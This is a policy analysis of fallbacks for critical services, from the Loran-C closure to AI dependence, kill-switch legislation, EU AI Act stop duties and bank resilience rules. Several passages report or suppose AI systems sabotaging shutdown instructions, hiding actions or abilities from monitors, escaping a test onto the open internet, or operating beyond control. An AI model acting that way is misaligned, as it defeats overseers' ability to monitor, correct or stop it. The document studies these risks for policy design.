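Congress allowed the closure on condition that the Coast Guard certified it would not harm the safety of ships and DHS certified that the country did not need the Loran-C infrastructure as a back-up to GPS. Both did so. Yet in the notice announcing the closure, *Terminate Long Range Aids to Navigation (Loran-C) Signal* (2010), the U.S. Coast Guard added that DHS was still studying whether critical infrastructure needed a single national back-up for precise time. As the Coast Guard said, Loran-C did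 not have to stay on the air for that study, but if the study found a need, the government would have to replace stations it had just taken apart.

The U.S. Coast Guard ended most Loran-C transmissions on 8 February 2010. Its *Termination of the Loran-C Signal* lists five stations as exceptions because of agreements with Canada and Russia. The Coast Guard also advised remaining users to move to GPS, which left them dependent on the system Loran-C could have backed up.

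### A signal without receivers

GPS receivers cannot pick up Loran-C signals, so the network was no help to a ship that carried only GPS. Even if Loran-C had worked throughout a GPS outage, it would have helped only the few people who had kept a Loran-C receiver.

Low use can also keep itself low. Manufacturers have little reason to design receivers for a service that the government may close, and users have little reason to buy them while GPS works and costs nothing. Officials can then cite low use as a reason to close the service, as they did in 2009.

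Britain has the same problem as it returns to eLoran. In January 2026 its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) arranged to buy prototype eLoran timing receivers from Chronos Technology for £200,000. DSIT's notice, *eLoran Timing Receivers* (2026), describes Chronos as the only supplier developing a suitable system.

### The break-even rule

A fallback is worth its cost if

yearly chance of failure × loss it prevents > yearly cost

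A fallback is worth keeping if the yearly chance of an outage is greater than the fallback's yearly cost divided by the loss it would prevent. RTI International's *Analyzing the Importance of the Global Positioning System Throughout the U.S. Economy* estimates that losing GPS would cost the United States $1 billion a day. If a fallback cost $36 million a year and prevented half of that loss, it would break even at a 7.2 percent yearly chance of a one-day outage. In a thirty-day outage it would prevent $15 billion in losses, so it would break even at a yearly chance of 0.24 percent.

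RTI says the daily loss from an outage "far outweighs" the cost of building back-ups. That comparison leaves out how often outages would happen, and even a very large loss may not justify a back-up if outages are rare enough.

Ground radio would probably also prevent much less than half the loss. Mason, Bonomo and colleagues (2021) examined a three-day outage caused by an extreme solar storm in *Analyzing a More Resilient National Positioning, Navigation, and Timing Capability*, a RAND study for DHS. Their estimates of daily losses in 16 sectors add up to between about $785 million and $1.3 billion, close to RTI's figure, although their summary puts the national cost at tens to hundreds of millions once people adapt. They estimated that eLoran would prevent only $144 million a day. They counted no savings in farming or container ports, for example, because machinery there needs far more accurate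 positions than eLoran provides.

Of that $144 million, $126 million is maritime and depends entirely on recreational boaters buying receivers. The other $18 million comes from banks and power companies that need precise time. The table applies the $36 million upkeep to each estimate and assumes that every day of an outage costs the same.

| Loss prevented each day | One-day outage | Three-day outage | Thirty-day outage |
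|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million (half of RTI's estimate) | 7.2 percent | 2.4 percent | 0.24 percent |
| $144 million (RAND, if boaters buy receivers) | 25 percent | 8.3 percent | 0.83 percent |
| $18 million (RAND, precise time only) | Two outages a year | 67 percent | 6.7 percent |

Mason and colleagues estimate that such a storm occurs about once a century, a 1 percent chance each year. Even with the boaters included, eLoran would save an average of about $4.3 million a year, far below its $36 million upkeep. At that storm frequency, it would pay for itself only if the outage lasted more than 25 days. On these figures, the closure was reasonable if the main danger was a short outage. The $36 million was the cost of running the older Loran-C in 2010, so an upgraded network would probably have had to prevent greater losses to break even.

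A planner should add up the losses prevented across every kind of failure before deciding, because each kind alone may not justify the upkeep. Suppose the yearly chances are 15 percent for a one-day outage, 1 percent for a three-day outage and 0.3 percent for a thirty-day outage. At $144 million a day, the fallback prevents average losses of $21.6 million, $4.3 million and $13 million a year, respectively. The total of $38.9 million just exceeds the upkeep.

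### Problems with the inputs

Mason and colleagues found too little data for defensible estimates of these chances, so they asked what someone would have to believe to justify a back-up. In different passages they put the number of local jamming attacks needed at between about 20 and several hundred a decade. They knew of no such attacks so far, but that is weak evidence when the threat is changing. In November 2026 Britain's science minister said that interference with satellite signals was continuing at home and abroad (McDonald (2026), in *Science Minister speech at Royal Institute of Navigation*).

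The daily cost also varies with the season and the length of the outage. According to NIST, which commissioned RTI's study, an outage lasting several weeks could cost up to 50 percent more during the spring planting season. ExecutiveGov (2019) reported that maritime losses would be especially high from June to September. The $1 billion average comes from a thirty-day scenario, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *DOC Study on Economic Benefits of GPS*, so it may not fit a single day. In a long outage, back-up clocks that keep good time on the first day drift apart, which raises the daily cost, but people also find other ways to work, which lowers it.

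The average loss can understate the value of protection against a disaster. Households insure their homes even though premiums exceed the average loss, because they could not afford to rebuild after a fire. A government might likewise pay more than $36 million a year to avoid a small chance of losing phones, power and payments together. GPS World objected that cost-benefit analysis might be the wrong approach to GPS back-ups. This objection is strongest for long outages whose effects spread from one sector to the next, and weak for a few hours of lost navigation, which most people could manage with a map.

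The fallback may also fail when people need it. If there is a 70 percent chance that its stations and receivers will work during a GPS outage, the planner should count only 70 percent of the loss it could prevent. The break-even chance for a three-day outage then rises from 8.3 to 11.9 percent.

### Who pays and who benefits

The Coast Guard paid for Loran-C out of a budget meant largely for safety at sea. If the signal had kept a bank's clocks working, the benefit to the bank would not have appeared in the Coast Guard's accounts. An agency in this position can save money by closing a fallback that is worth more to the country than it costs.

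DHS has recommended that users, rather than the federal government, be responsible for dealing with temporary GPS outages. Users know which of their systems need precise time and can choose between buying a clock and waiting out the outage. Financial traders already buy their own back-ups because a timing failure would cost them so much.

This works less well when somebody else bears most of the loss. Suppose an outage has a 1 percent chance of happening each year and would cost a phone company $100,000 and its customers $1 million. A back-up clock costs $5,000 a year. The company's own expected loss is only $1,000 a year, so it has no financial reason to buy the clock. With the customers' losses included, the expected loss is $11,000 a year, so the clock is worth buying. A government could require the company to have a back-up clock, or could help pay for one, without building a national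 network.

A free national back-up can weaken private ones, because companies may stop maintaining their own clocks. Mason and colleagues assumed that no industry would discard its existing back-ups. If many did, an outage would cost more than the study estimated, and a flaw in the national system would affect all of them.

### Starting again

A 2018 law required the Secretary of Transportation to provide a "land-based, resilient, and reliable alternative timing system". The duty was "subject to the availability of appropriations" (Viodi, *Resilient Positioning, Navigation, and Timing*, 2021), so Congress also had to fund it. The law covered timing but not navigation, which RAND estimated would have been the larger benefit.

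Official advice then diverged. In a RAND study, Mason and colleagues concluded that federal spending on a GPS back-up "appears unwarranted at this time", though they listed a timing-only system among the cheaper options for officials who remained worried. But GPS World reported that telecommunications executives advising President Biden urged him to fund a national timing network. According to Inside GNSS's *Washington View*, the Transportation Department distanced itself somewhat from the RAND study. In September 2025 the United States and Britain agreed to cooperate more closely on keeping precise time available.

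Britain has gone further towards a new ground network. It promised a proposal for eLoran in 2023 (Hansard, 2023). In November 2025 it set aside £71 million to begin the work, citing an estimate that one day without satellite navigation could cost the economy £1.4 billion (UK government, *Landmark government investment to safeguard the essential signals we all rely on*). Lord Vallance, the science minister at the time, said the service would cover the whole country by 2030 (*Lord Vallance speech at Royal Institute of Navigation*, 2025). He argued that Britain needed ground stations more urgently than its own navigation satellites because ground signals are harder to jam.

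In an earlier notice, DSIT (2025) had planned a contract to build and run the network from April 2027 to December 2030. A separate £6 million military project aims to produce a portable version by April 2028, according to the UK government's *UK Armed Forces better protected with new jamming-proof navigation tech*. In his November 2026 speech, McDonald said only that the government had "engaged industry on a future UK capability", without announcing an eLoran contract or repeating the 2030 date. He committed a further £180 million to a national timing centre, which should begin limited operation in 2027.

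The British timetable shows why a government should consider the cost of rebuilding a fallback before closing it. Closing Loran-C saved roughly $576 million over 16 years, at $36 million a year and ignoring inflation. Mason and colleagues estimate that dedicated alternatives would cost between hundreds of millions and billions of dollars over a decade, so the savings might pay for one of the cheaper ones. But a new network takes years to build, and the savings would not protect users if GPS failed before the network was ready.

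A planner can include the possible cost of rebuilding in the rule. Suppose there is a one-in-three chance of wanting the fallback again within ten years, and that rebuilding would cost $300 million. The expected cost of rebuilding is then $100 million, or $10 million a year, which cuts the real saving from closure from $36 million to $26 million a year. The break-even chance for a three-day outage falls from 8.3 to 6 percent.

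### Applying the rule to AI

An AI system may save far more money than closing Loran-C did, relative to the size of the organisation, which makes a full human fallback hard to justify. The benefits office would need 400 sorters to sort all 10,000 daily claims by hand, and it has only 60. At an assumed $60,000 each, the 340 extra sorters would cost $20.4 million a year. In a ten-day outage, they would prevent a backlog of 85,000 claims, worth $17 million if the office values each claim kept out of the backlog at $200. The extra staff would therefore pay for themselves only if such outages happened more than once a year.

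A partial fallback can be far better value. A rule-based program that costs $200,000 a year to maintain and sorts 6,000 claims a day would prevent $12 million of harm in the same outage. It would break even if the yearly chance of such an outage were 1.7 percent, or about one in 60 years. The office should value urgent claims much more highly than others, which could also justify keeping enough staff to sort the urgent ones by hand.

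AI companies have outages often enough that the office can use past outage rates in this calculation. It has no past rates for a hidden trigger or a sudden government order, so for those it can only calculate the break-even probability and judge whether the actual probability is likely to be higher.

The calculation also has to account for fading skills. A Loran station needed repairs and new parts, but its operators could test the signal every day. Sorters who are out of practice draw the same salaries but prevent less harm. If lack of practice halved the harm they prevented, the break-even chance would double.

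## What laws and regulators require

A hospital may count only its own losses and go without a fallback that its patients need, as a phone company might when deciding whether to buy a back-up clock. A legal duty to have one can correct this.

By December 2026, lawmakers and regulators had taken three approaches. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), still a bill in the U.S. Congress, would require the largest AI companies to be able to shut their models down. The EU's AI Act requires a stop control on high-risk systems, a category that includes many uses in public benefits, credit and critical infrastructure. Financial regulators in Britain and the EU require banks to keep their services running, whatever technology they use.

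| | AI Kill Switch Act (US bill) | EU AI Act | UK and EU financial rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the duties | Companies that sell access to very costly models | Suppliers and users of high-risk systems | Banks and other financial firms |
| Ability to stop the AI | Required | Required | Not the main aim |
| Ability to carry on without it | The Homeland Security Secretary must consider requiring it | Back-up plans are one permitted way to make a system robust | Required if the service would otherwise be down too long |
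| Status in December 2026 | In a House committee | In force, but the high-risk duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 | Fully in force since 2025 |

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The bill covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. A company has duties if it operates such a system, offers it to others, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These criteria cover the main AI developers and might cover a cloud company that resells their models, but not a hospital or benefits office that only uses one.

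If the US AI Kill Switch Act became law, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have 90 days to issue rules requiring the AI companies it covers to keep the ability to stop a model from answering, cut off some or all of its users, and shut it down. Companies would also have to report serious incidents within 15 days. They would carry out any shutdown themselves, and the government would not get its own switch, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*.

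The bill mentions back-ups only in a list of measures that the Secretary must consider when writing the rules, so the Secretary could decide not to require them. The list includes slowing a model down (throttling) and moving the operations that depend on it to "a backup system or an earlier version". The Secretary must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. Summaries of the bill tend to omit the distinction between considering a measure and requiring it. The sponsors' press release, Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), presents the ability to throttle a model as a duty, but throttling is on the same list.

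Even a firm rule could not make the AI developer responsible for the whole switch to an older model. The developer can keep that model running and send a customer's requests to it, but only the customer can check whether it sorts their claims or reads their scans correctly. The older model may also be the wrong replacement. For example, if the new model had hidden its actions from a monitor, officials would have reason to suspect the previous version too.

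The Secretary could order a shutdown or a milder measure after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Unintended behaviour counts if it kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in economic damage. Other incidents count even if nobody is hurt, such as when a model sabotages a shutdown instruction, hides its abilities from a monitor, or pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. Defying an order could cost a company $20 million a day, ten times the maximum for other violations.

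The company would have to tell users about the order as far as practicable, but the bill sets no notice period. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary would then have five days to decide. The order would stay in effect meanwhile, and if the Secretary did not respond, the request would be treated as refused. The company would also have 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. A benefits office that depended on the model would have no right of appeal under the bill. If the company's appeal succeeded after a week, the office would have 42,500 claims waiting, based on the earlier figures. Perez notes that the bill sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for resuming service.

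The bill does not clearly cover the two best-known incidents of summer 2026. The June directive rested on a jailbreak and a fear of foreign access. Neither is a covered incident in itself, so the government would probably still have used export controls. The Hugging Face attack began during a test of an unreleased OpenAI model, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out, and the bill excludes incidents during structured testing. Officials could argue that the agents had left the test once they reached the open internet.

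On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected caucus chair, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. Otherwise it will lapse in January, and he will have to introduce it again in a Congress that his party controls. Lau, Frame and colleagues wrote on 1 December that the new Congress's AI policy was still unclear (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

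### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to give the people overseeing them a stop button or a similar procedure for interrupting the system. When interrupted, the system must "come to a halt in a safe state". Perez notes that the Act does not define this phrase.

Whether a model can stop safely depends on the work it does. If it controls a ventilator, stopping is safe only if something else keeps the patient breathing, so Article 14 may in effect require a fallback for such equipment. A model that sorts benefit claims can halt in a safe state without a fallback, even if thousands of people are left waiting for money, because Article 14 covers the AI system and leaves whoever runs the service responsible for keeping it going.

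AI agents are harder to stop safely. Perez lists six places where someone could interrupt an agent, from the model to the power supply, and different companies may control them. Stopping the model does not cancel the instructions it has already issued. For example, an office might stop an agent after it has ordered 300 benefit payments but before the bank confirms them. Staff who take over might then pay all 300 people again, unless they have a record of the orders that does not depend on the agent.

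Article 15 comes closer to requiring a fallback. It says that suppliers may make a system robust through redundancy, which may include back-up or fail-safe plans. Because of the word "may", a supplier can comply without a back-up if it makes the system robust in another way. The duty applies to the product the supplier sells, so it does not cover a hospital's plan for working on paper.

Under Article 26, organisations that use a high-risk system must suspend its use and inform the supplier and the authorities if they have reason to think that it presents a risk. This discourages organisations without a fallback from looking hard for risks. A hospital, for example, might have to turn patients away if it suspended its model.

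The European Commission can also require the developer of a general-purpose model to withdraw it from the market. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. After a withdrawal, organisations that had built services on the model could lose access to it, much as Fable 5's customers did in June.

The stop and robustness duties for high-risk systems were due in August 2026 and August 2027 but do not apply yet. Shelby describes a provisional agreement to delay them, the Digital Omnibus, and the National Law Review reported that it took effect on 27 July 2026. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

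Perez examined forty AI laws, standards and company policies and found binding stop requirements in only seven. Three of those, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, apply to an AI system while it is running. Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, lets state agencies require a suspension after a serious incident.

### Rules for banks

British financial regulators require banks to identify their important services, list what each one depends on, and set their own impact tolerance for each, which is how long customers could manage without it. The regulators do not prescribe a number of hours. Banks must then show that they could stay within the tolerance in a severe but plausible disruption. The transition period for these rules ended in 2025. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to test their technology, report incidents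 and manage their dependence on suppliers.

Shelby argues that both regimes already cover AI, because a model that supports a payment service is a resource like any other. He suspects that many firms overlook this because separate teams handle AI risk and resilience, and they rarely share a list. The AI risk team may confirm that a model is fair and accurate without anyone asking what would happen if its supplier withdrew it.

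A bank cannot see how many competitors rely on the same model or have chosen the same back-up. If a supplier's failure would threaten the financial system, the UK Treasury can designate that supplier a critical third party, which brings it under the regulators' supervision. Commentators expect the major AI and cloud companies to be among those designated.

Shelby sorts AI dependencies into four tiers by how important the service is and what could replace the AI. He calls a dependency "substitutable" if the firm could adopt another model within acceptable time and effort, "degradable" if it could revert to a reduced service or a process without AI, and "irreducible" if it could do neither.

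| Tier | Dependency | What the firm should do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Critical, with nothing to take over | Tell the board, plan an exit, seek assurance from the supplier and work to create an alternative |
| 2 | Critical, but another model or a reduced service can take over | Set limits for running without the AI and rehearse the switch |
| 3 | Less important, with nothing to take over | Monitor it, and check that the firm has not come to rely on it more |
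| 4 | Less important and easy to replace | Ordinary monitoring and change control |

A dependency can move up to Tier 1 without anyone deciding that it should. If the people a fallback relies on have left or can no longer do the work, Shelby calls the fallback "fictional" and treats the dependency as irreducible, regardless of the firm's records.

### A bank that replaces its payment rules

Shelby applies the tiers to the firm that replaces its rule-based payment monitoring with a machine-learning model. His example has no figures, so the ones here are invented to illustrate the stakes. Suppose 200 suspicious payments pass through a bank each day. The model raises 1,000 alerts, which include 180 of those payments, and staff check every alert. The old rules raised 5,000 alerts to catch 140, so the bank needed five times as many staff to check alerts. The table shows how the bank would manage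 each day if it lost the model.

| What the bank has kept | Alerts raised | Alerts staff can check | Suspicious payments caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old rules and all the old staff | 5,000 | 5,000 | 140 |
| The old rules, but only the current staff | 5,000 | 1,000 | 28 |
| A narrower set of rules and the current staff | 1,000 | 1,000 | 80 |
| Only the current staff | None | 1,000 | None |

If the bank has scrapped the rules, it has a Tier 1 dependency. If it has kept the rules but cut the staff, its records will probably list the dependency as Tier 2, yet it would catch only 28 of 200 suspicious payments. Narrower rules, aimed at the payments most likely to be suspicious, would let the same staff catch nearly three times as many, but the bank would have to write and test those rules in advance.

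The bank also needs a limit on wrong answers. Shelby points out that a model that drifts could start blocking legitimate payments or letting suspicious ones through. Customers will soon complain about blocked payments, but the bank may not hear about the suspicious ones for weeks.

The right threshold for switching depends on the fallback. With the old rules and all the old staff, the bank should switch once the model catches fewer than 140 suspicious payments a day. With the narrower rules, it should switch only once the model catches fewer than 80. A bank that saves money on its fallback therefore has to tolerate a much worse model before switching makes sense. The daily total is a poor guide if the bank suspects tampering, because an attacker may be choosing which payments get through.

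The bank can't count the suspicious payments it misses, but it can run 100 invented ones through the model each day. A healthy model will miss about 10. If staff investigate whenever it misses 21 or more, they will have a false alarm about once every three and a half years. If the model drops from catching 90 percent of suspicious payments to 70 percent, they have about a 98 percent chance of noticing on the first day. This works even on a model that the bank rents through an API. The test detects only failures on the kinds of payment it includes, so staff have to keep adding new kinds.

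Shelby accepts that his categories are qualitative, and he doesn't give a cost for any of the treatments. A bank could use the tiers to decide which dependencies to address first, but it would need something like the break-even rule to decide how much to spend on each.

### A duty to provide a minimum service

A British bank could stay within its impact tolerance by switching to another AI model, which might share the first one's fault. Perez's proposed minimum-service duty for hospitals, banks and utilities is stricter because it would apply during any AI-related interruption. He argues that existing law contains no such duty, citing American continuity rules for hospitals, banks and the electricity grid. None of these rules requires an operator to be able to deliver its service without AI.

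US federal agencies could likewise use another model to meet their twelve-hour limit for resuming essential functions. A presidential order on AI, signed a week before the June withdrawal, assigns several officials to defend federal systems. According to Perez, it does not specify who may halt a model in use. NIST's voluntary framework for AI risk recommends working mechanisms to override or deactivate a system. The guidance for utilities is also voluntary, and GSA's new contract clause mainly covers other matters.

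Perez would let each sector's rules set the level of minimum service. Those rules would also have to set how long the service must last. The benefits office could provide its minimum service on the first day but not after four days, so it would have passed a regulator's one-day test.

He adds that the regulator should have a plan for working without any system it may order shut down. If officials used Claude to analyse incident reports, for example, shutting it down would deprive them of their main tool, so they might hesitate to give the order.

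His other proposals would make it easier for a fallback to take over. The law could require a delay before an agent's payments or deletions become final, so that a person has time to intervene. It could also require institutions to keep copies of essential records where an agent cannot reach them, and to test that they can restore the records from those copies. An offline copy of patients' blood types would have helped the Hillel Yaffe hospital after the ransomware attack, and would help a hospital whose agent had corrupted its records.

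### How fallbacks affect the decision to shut AI down

Officials may be slow to stop a dangerous model if they think stopping it will also cause great harm. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) considers extreme cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and governments may have to cut off data centres, networks or even electricity. He argues that leaders are more likely to authorise such measures if they know the harm will be manageable, so he wants governments to strengthen supplies of food, medicine and power beforehand.

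The same reasoning applies, on a smaller scale, to a model that many essential services use. Suppose officials think there is a probability p that the model is dangerous. If it is, leaving it on will cause harm D. Shutting it down will cause harm C whether it is dangerous or not. They should shut it down if

p × D > C

If the harm, D, is $10 billion and a shutdown would cost $2 billion, officials should wait until the probability of danger reaches 20 percent. If fallbacks cut the cost of a shutdown to $500 million, the threshold falls to 5 percent. Evidence of a hidden fault may build up slowly, so the lower threshold could let officials act before the harm occurs. The formula assumes that a shutdown prevents all the harm, which is doubtful for an agent whose earlier instructions are still being carried out.

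Fallbacks that make shutdowns less disruptive may also lead officials to order more unnecessary ones. If officials act whenever they are 5 percent sure that a shutdown is needed, about 19 of every 20 shutdowns will be unnecessary. A government that can stop a model with little disruption to the public may also be more willing to do so for a bad reason, and some observers saw the June directive as a punishment. Better fallbacks therefore strengthen the case for Perez's proposed limits on emergency orders. An order would have to state its reasons, expire after a short time unless the agency showed that it was still necessary, and specify what would allow service to resume.

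Gruetzemacher reasons about how leaders would behave but does not show that they have behaved this way. He also limits the benefit to AI systems that deliberately resist control. For accidental failures, he recommends automatic circuit breakers, which cut a system off without waiting for permission. An organisation that relies on a system with a circuit breaker needs a fallback even more, because nobody will check whether the organisation is ready before the system is cut off.

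Records of past incidents provide little evidence about whether dependence on AI systems prevents people from shutting them down. Perez had two language models classify reported AI incidents and analysed 1,213 of them. In about 80 percent, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but did not happen, people usually lacked the legal authority, although for physical harms and AI agents they usually lacked the technical means. The classification had no category for dependence, so it cannot show how often people left a harmful system running because they depended on it.

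California's S.B. 1047, which failed in 2024, would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. The Kill Switch Act would require the Secretary to do the same. Neither bill would require the operators of that infrastructure to prepare for a shutdown.

### Objections to a legal duty

A duty to maintain full service would be too expensive for many organisations. It would cost the benefits office $20.4 million a year in extra salaries. The office could provide a minimum service, at least at first, with a rule-based program and 48 sorters for about $3.1 million a year. But if it had planned to replace those sorters with AI, a duty to provide even the minimum service would eliminate the expected saving, and managers would have good reason to oppose it.

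Small organisations would pay more for each person they serve, because some costs do not depend on size. If documenting, testing and reporting on a fallback costs $100,000 a year, an office with 10,000 claims a day would pay 4 cents a claim, while an office with 200 would pay $2. Several small offices could share a program and a yearly test, although a fault in the program would then affect them all. Regulators could instead exempt small organisations. That is reasonable for a small AI developer whose customers can go elsewhere, but less so for a town's only waterworks.

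Organisations might also respond by writing plans that nobody could carry out. A British bank sets its own impact tolerance, so it could be tempted to choose one that a weak fallback would meet. Supervisors could ask for results as well as plans, including when staff last worked a full day without the model, how many cases they finished and how many they got wrong. They could also choose the day of the test, so that a firm could not bring in extra people for it. Checking is easiest when a rule contains a number. An inspector can time a move to a grid operator's back-up control centre, but would find it much harder to judge whether an AI system is robust.

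Sectors also differ too much for one rule to suit all. Benefits staff can sort urgent claims by hand, but no crew could manually coordinate thousands of rooftop solar panels. In an ordinary outage, a second AI model may serve the public better than people with paper forms. These differences are a reason to let each firm or sector set its own limits, as British banks do. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority also argues that AI changes too quickly for prescriptive rules.

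When limits are set separately, the plans may not fit together. Suppose a water company plans to supply 60 percent of normal demand without its AI, while the local hospital's plan assumes a full supply. Each plan could satisfy its own regulator, but the hospital would still run short of water for sterilising instruments. Somebody has to compare the plans before an emergency, and none of the three approaches gives anyone that job.
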